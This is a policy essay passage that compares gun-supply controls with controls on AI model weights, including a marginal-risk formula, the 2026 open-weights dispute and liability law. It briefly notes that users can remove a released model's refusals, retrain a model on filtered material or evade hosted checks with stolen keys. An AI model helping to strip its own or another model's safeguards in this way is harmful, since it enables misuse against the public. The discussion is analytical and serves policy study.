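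A company that hosts a model may have logs linking a request to an account, though if the request was made with a stolen key, the logs will show the victim's account. For downloaded weights, police have to rely on ordinary evidence, such as saved conversations on a suspect's laptop or payments for rented processors. Finding the model on the laptop proves little, since having a copy of public weights is lawful.

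## Whether closing a channel reduces misuse

Closing one route to a gun prevents crime only if some of the people who would have used that route don't find another. A man who fails a background check may give up, or he may borrow a pistol from a cousin the same day. Supporters of gun-supply laws hope to make getting a gun slower, more expensive or riskier for people who shouldn't have one. Even a few days' delay could matter, since many offenders get a gun shortly before they use it.

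Some criminals already seem to find guns hard to get. According to *The Underground Gun Market*, robbers with guns are 12.5 percentage points more likely to succeed than robbers with knives and take almost twice as much when they succeed, yet most robberies don't involve a gun. Some robbers may not know where to get one, and others may fear a longer sentence.

Criminologists have long disagreed about what an attacker does without a gun. In 1958, Marvin Wolfgang argued that taking guns away would prevent few killings, because most killers would pick another weapon. Franklin Zimring later found that gunshot wounds from larger-calibre guns were more often fatal, although the people using those guns had no obvious reason to be more intent on killing. In 2013, about 15% of serious injuries from gun attacks were fatal, compared with 1.2% for knife attacks. An attacker who switches from a gun to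 a knife is therefore less likely to kill, even if he attacks as many people.

A simple formula combines the two kinds of switching:

reduction in harm = c × (1 − s) × (1 − e)

Here c is the share of harm that came through the closed channel, and s is the share of its users who get the same thing elsewhere. The rest use a worse tool, and e is the harm they do with it as a fraction of the harm they would have done with the original one. Suppose a channel supplies 20% of crime guns, half its buyers find another source, and the others use knives, which are about a thirteenth as deadly. Closing the channel would cut deaths by about 9%. If nine in ten buyers found another source, it would cut them by less than 2%.

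### Permits and background checks

A permit-to-purchase law requires official approval, usually from the police, before someone can buy a gun. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) studied these laws in 48 states from 1976 to 2022. It compared the change in a state's homicide rate after it passed a law with the change in other states over the same years, adjusting for factors such as poverty, imprisonment and other gun laws. Requiring a permit for every gun was associated with an 18.3% lower rate of firearm homicide. Homicides without a gun showed no clear change, as we would expect if the permits were responsible.

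The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9% to 32%. Only seven states had such a law in 2022, and they may have adopted it when gun homicide was already falling. Just before adoption, the trend in about half of the adopting states differed moderately from the trend elsewhere.

Studies of individual states offer some evidence that closing a channel reduces misuse. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review, reports a 40% fall in firearm homicide linked to Connecticut's 1995 permit law. That estimate compared Connecticut with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the law. A simpler comparison gave a smaller fall. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026) reports that firearm homicide has risen after states repealed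 permit laws. An existing trend is less likely to explain both a fall after adoption and a rise after repeal.

There is less evidence that permits reduce diversion. Across 54 American cities, laws that let officials refuse a permit at their discretion were associated with less in-state gun trafficking, but the association disappeared after adjusting for local gun ownership. Permit laws may reduce trafficking by reducing gun ownership, or they may be easier to pass in states with few gun owners.

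*Effect on background checks of newly-enacted comprehensive background check policies* (Castillo-Carniglia, Webster and Wintemute, 2019) cites a finding that 95% of prohibited people who got guns for crime used sellers who didn't have to check them. Requiring background checks on private sales is meant to close this gap, but those sellers include drug dealers and friends, many of whom would ignore a new law.

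Charbonneau and colleagues estimated how non-fatal gun crime changed after five states extended background checks to private sales. Compared with synthetic controls, the states had 0.5 more gun robberies per 100,000 people (95% confidence interval −9.7 to 8.4) and 0.4 more gun assaults (−8.7 to 10.9). Neither result is distinguishable from zero. However, the paper's figures imply averages of roughly 30 gun robberies and 42 gun assaults per 100,000, so the study could have missed a fall of about a third in robberies or a fifth in assaults. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* (Kagawa, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2023) found no reliable reduction in gun deaths either.

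Poor compliance may explain these results. If sellers obey a new law, the number of background checks should rise. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues estimated that handgun checks rose 18% in Oregon, though this could have been chance (p = 0.074), and only 4% in Washington. Private transfers made up 1.3% of Washington's checks in the first year of its law and 4.8% in the latest year available. Charbonneau and colleagues cite national survey estimates that 28% to 43% of guns come from someone other than a licensed dealer. Some of those are gifts and inheritances, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many private sellers in Washington skipped the check. If so, the law never really closed the channel, and its failure is little evidence of what an enforced check would do.

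Permits may work better because they are harder to ignore. Siegel points out that applicants usually have to appear in person at a police agency, which can search state records that a federal check may miss. But his results don't prove that permits work better than checks alone. He linked checks alone to a 3.7% rise in firearm homicide, with an interval from a 5.3% fall to a 13.6% rise, which slightly overlaps the interval for permits.

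The research organisation RAND (2026) weighed 207 studies of 18 types of gun policy in the latest edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*. It became more confident that permit laws may reduce both gun homicides and total homicides. According to We Are The Mighty, a military news site, RAND still rates this evidence as limited but finds moderate evidence that background checks on private sales reduce total homicides.

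That order looks odd beside the recent null results, but the ratings describe the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect. RAND also published its review a few weeks before Charbonneau and colleagues published their study. Siegel adds that until recently researchers rarely distinguished checks at the point of sale from checks that form part of a permit system. Older studies may therefore have credited private-sale checks with some of the effect of permits. *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* (Murphy and Morral, 2026) describes a related difficulty in isolating the effect of any one gun law.

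### Monthly limits and suspect dealers

Virginia once limited each customer to one handgun a month. The state then became a much less important source of guns trafficked to Massachusetts and other states with strict gun laws, according to *The Underground Gun Market*. Cook and Pollack warn that the market adapts, so a law can change where traffickers buy without depriving criminals of guns. In the 54 cities, monthly purchase limits had no detectable effect on trafficking within a state.

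A monthly limit on gun purchases mostly affects people who buy in bulk. More than half of ATF's trafficking cases involved five guns or fewer, and the limit wouldn't stop a woman from buying one pistol for her boyfriend. It might still hamper trafficking in the few large cases that account for most of the guns, unless the trafficker recruits more buyers.

Action against dealers has produced larger measured effects on new crime guns. Around 2000, Chicago, Detroit and Gary sent undercover officers into suspect shops to attempt illegal purchases, and followed up with lawsuits. In *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers*, Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues (2006) counted the guns that police recovered within a year of sale, before and after the stings, in these three cities and in comparison cities. In Chicago, the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46.4% (95% confidence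 interval 30.5% to 58.6%). It fell gradually in Detroit and didn't change significantly in Gary.

In May 1999, a Milwaukee gun shop stopped selling small, cheap handguns. It had sold a little over half of the guns that the city's police recovered from criminals shortly after sale. The number of such guns traced to the shop then fell by 73%, and the city's total fell by 44%. The shop's decline alone would have cut the total by about 40%, so few buyers seem to have gone to another shop for a new gun.

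Buyers may have switched to older guns. The Milwaukee and Chicago figures count only recently sold guns, and the median crime gun in Chicago was first sold more than ten years before its recovery. If a tenth of Chicago's crime guns were less than a year old, cutting that group by 46% would reduce the total by under 5%, even if no buyers switched to older guns. Neither city's figures show whether shootings fell.

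| Control | Effect on diversion | Effect on violence |
|---|---|---|
| Permit to purchase | Less trafficking within states, but not after adjusting for gun ownership | Firearm homicide 18% lower across states; 40% lower in Connecticut by one method |
| Checks on private sales | Less trafficking within states; 18% more checks in Oregon, little change in Washington | Recent studies find no clear effect; RAND finds moderate evidence of fewer homicides |
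| One handgun a month | Fewer guns from Virginia to strict states; no effect found within states | Not established |
| Action against dealers | New crime guns down 46% in Chicago, no significant change in Gary | Not measured |

The evidence that narrowing a channel reduces gun misuse is reasonable but uneven. The controls with the best evidence of reducing violence have weak evidence of reducing diversion, while action against dealers has the best evidence on diversion and weak evidence on violence.

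### What a developer can do before release

A developer has the most control over a model before anyone else gets the weights. It can withhold the weights, delay their release, give them only to approved recipients, or filter dangerous material out of the training data. The table compares these options, and those that remain after release, with gun controls. The pairings are loose, and nobody seems to have tested whether the effects of gun controls carry over to models.

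| Control on a model | Nearest gun control | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the weights | Ban on making machine guns for civilians | Customers can still use the model through hosted access |
| Delaying release | Waiting period | The delay ends for everyone at once |
| Gated release | Permit to purchase | One public leak ends the restriction for everyone |
| Filtering training data | Import ban on small, cheap handguns | Users can supply the missing material later |
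| Removal by a host | Action against a suspect dealer | One surviving copy can replace all the others |
| Checks by a hosted service | Dealer's background check | People who run the model themselves avoid them |
| Punishing harmful use | Longer sentences for using a gun in a crime | Investigators often can't tell that someone used a model |

Withholding a model's weights resembles Congress's 1986 machine-gun ban. Cook and Pollack wrote in 2017 that criminals rarely seemed to use fully automatic weapons, which suggests that the restrictions had worked. People have since got around them with devices that convert semi-automatic guns to fully automatic fire. Malicious users could similarly retrain a weaker model that is already public.

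A waiting period for gun purchases gives an angry buyer time to calm down. Delaying the release of a model's weights won't change a fraudster's mind, but it gives other people time to prepare. For example, the developer might tell software companies about the flaws its model can find, and release the weights after the companies have fixed them. If nobody uses the delay to prepare, it only postpones the harm.

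Gated release is closest to a permit requirement, since someone examines each applicant. But a permit law covers every licensed dealer in the state, while a developer screens applicants only for its own models, so an applicant it rejects can download a rival's model.

Filtering training data changes the product for every user. The 1968 gun law similarly banned imports of small or low-quality handguns with no sporting purpose, but American factories could still make them, and the Milwaukee shop was selling cheap handguns three decades later. Filtering should outlast guardrails, because a user who removes a model's refusals gets access only to what the model already knows. To restore filtered material, a user has to find it and retrain the model on it, or paste it into each request. Those steps will stop fewer experts than beginners. Filtering also makes the model less useful to researchers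 who need the same material for lawful work.

### What remains after release

Once weights are public, the developer depends on other people to limit misuse. Websites can remove uncensored versions, which may discourage newcomers even though copies survive. Few of the Milwaukee shop's customers seem to have switched to another shop, but searching for another website is easier than driving to another shop.

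Companies that run open-weight models for customers can refuse requests and close accounts. These controls matter most for crimes that need a lot of computing, but people can evade account checks by using stolen or resold access.

Governments can also punish misuse. About half of American states have passed laws that lengthen sentences for crimes committed with a gun, and *The Underground Gun Market* reports some signs that these laws reduced gun use. Police can also act before a gun is misused, because a person with a felony conviction commits a crime just by having a pistol. Having public weights is legal, so police normally have to wait for evidence of a planned or completed crime.

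Researchers would struggle to evaluate controls on model weights the way they have evaluated gun laws. They could study gun permit laws because some states had them and others didn't, and because Missouri repealed its law in 2007. A model released on the internet is available in every state on the same day, which leaves no comparison group. The best chance may be to study what happens when a host deletes a popular group of uncensored models. Researchers could measure switching by checking whether downloads of similar models rise elsewhere and whether new applications stop using the deleted ones, but this wouldn't measure the effect on crime.

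### How to calculate marginal risk

The formula for gun channels also gives the marginal risk of releasing a model. Everyone who would misuse the model's weights gets them because of the release, so c is 1. The share of the harm that the release adds is then (1 − s)(1 − e), where s is the share of malicious users who could have used an equally good model, and e is the share of the other users' harm that they could have done with something worse.

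Suppose a new model is about as good as several that are already public. If 95% of malicious users would have used one of those, and the rest could have done 80% as much harm with other tools, the release accounts for only 1% of the harm done with the model. Now suppose it is the first public model to have a dangerous ability. If 20% of malicious users could have got the same ability through hosted access, and the rest could have done 30% as much harm without it, the release accounts for 56%. These numbers are invented, but they show why two people who agree on the method can disagree completely about a particular model.

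Neither quantity is easy to measure. A developer can estimate part of e by giving some people the new model and a similar group existing tools, then comparing how well they do the same task. But volunteers in a trial may be less persistent or more skilled than criminals. To estimate s, researchers would have to ask offenders what they would have used instead.

The comparison also depends on what is already public. Suppose each new release makes malicious users 5% more dangerous than the previous one. Every developer could truthfully say that its own release added little, but after 14 releases malicious users would be about twice as dangerous. Measuring each model against the tools available at some fixed date would show the total increase, but a developer could not learn from it whether holding back its own model would help, because a competitor might release a similar one the following week.

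Dealers in other states weaken a state's strict gun laws, much as model releases in other countries weaken one country's restrictions. But the guns have to be driven across the state border a carload at a time, while a model released in one country is available almost everywhere within hours.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

The policy debate intensified in July 2026 after a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as good as the best American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. It noted that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones, as critics such as the Trump administration adviser David Sacks have argued.

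Two days later, OpenAI signed an industry letter defending open weights, along with Nvidia, Meta, Google and many others. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that a ban would still be the wrong response, for three main reasons:

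- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses.
- Outside researchers can examine open models, while closed ones can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.
- Relying on a few closed models weakens competition and leaves important technology in the hands of a few companies.

The argument about defenders is a good reason to give them capable models, but it doesn't by itself require giving the weights to everyone. A hospital's security team could get the weights through a gated release. Still, gates tend to favour large, well-known organisations, and a small company might wait months for approval while its attackers used a stolen account. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) makes the related objection that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors. It also lists lawful work for which open models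 remain important, including analysing sensitive data and authorised security testing.

Anthropic replied with a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who denied ever seeking a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He also opposes barring American businesses from using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models. Gun-rights groups make the same objection to many gun laws, which they say bind mainly the people who were going to obey them.

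Amodei disagrees with the letter about defence. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In his example from biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute even in the best case. The letter mostly discusses cybersecurity, where defenders can often respond much faster, so both could be right about their own examples.

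He proposes mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would exempt less capable ones. The letter asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warns against premature restrictions. Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible when a product's maker can recall it. With public weights, the harm may be demonstrated too late to withdraw the model, and serious misuse can take years to appear, as it did with printed guns. But a test might find a danger that never materialises, and the public would lose a useful model unnecessarily.

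Mandatory tests in one country would also leave malicious users free to download models from another. Amodei agrees and says testing would have to be global. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it could be a victim too. He also wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, and action against companies that train models on huge numbers of answers from a rival's model. Both measures are meant to slow the training of powerful models abroad, so they could reduce the supply of substitutes, but neither affects models that are already public.

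Nearly everyone in this dispute has a financial interest in it. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, other signatories host open models or build products with them, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. These interests are a reason to check their claims, but don't show who is right about substitutes or defence.

### Who pays for the harm

Lawsuits could also discourage diversion by making a company pay for harm it carelessly allowed. In the late 1990s, several American cities sued gun makers over how they designed and marketed guns, hoping to repeat the states' success against tobacco companies. Congress ended most of these cases in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which generally shields makers and dealers from civil suits over crimes other people commit with their guns. One of its exceptions lets a victim sue a company that knowingly broke a law on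 selling or marketing guns, if the violation led to the harm.

Mexico tried to use that exception in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. It argued that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew sold to traffickers for Mexican cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in June 2025. The Court had little doubt that some dealers make illegal sales and that the makers know it. But aiding a crime requires taking part in it and wanting it to succeed, and the Court found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this. The makers mostly sold to wholesalers, and Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales they had assisted.

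No comparable federal statute seems to protect AI developers, and none seems to make them generally liable for what strangers do with public weights, so ordinary law would apply. A claim that a developer aided a crime would face much the same obstacle as Mexico's. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the group behind it use services open to everyone. A developer that offers the same file to everyone, knowing that some people will misuse it, is in a similar position, unlike one that designs and advertises a model for fraud.

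A negligence claim might do better, because the victim would need to show only carelessness, such as releasing a model without testing it for an obvious danger. The 2005 Act blocks most such claims against gun makers. A victim suing an AI developer would still have to persuade a court that the developer owed strangers a duty of care and remained responsible despite the criminal's deliberate act. The victim would also have to prove which model the criminal used and that the crime would not have happened without it, which is a question of marginal risk.

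Even a successful lawsuit against a developer of open-weight models would work differently from one against a gun maker. A gun maker that fears liability can stop supplying a shop whose guns keep turning up in crime and still sell through other shops. A developer can't cut off users once the weights are public, so the threat of a lawsuit can influence only what it does before release.
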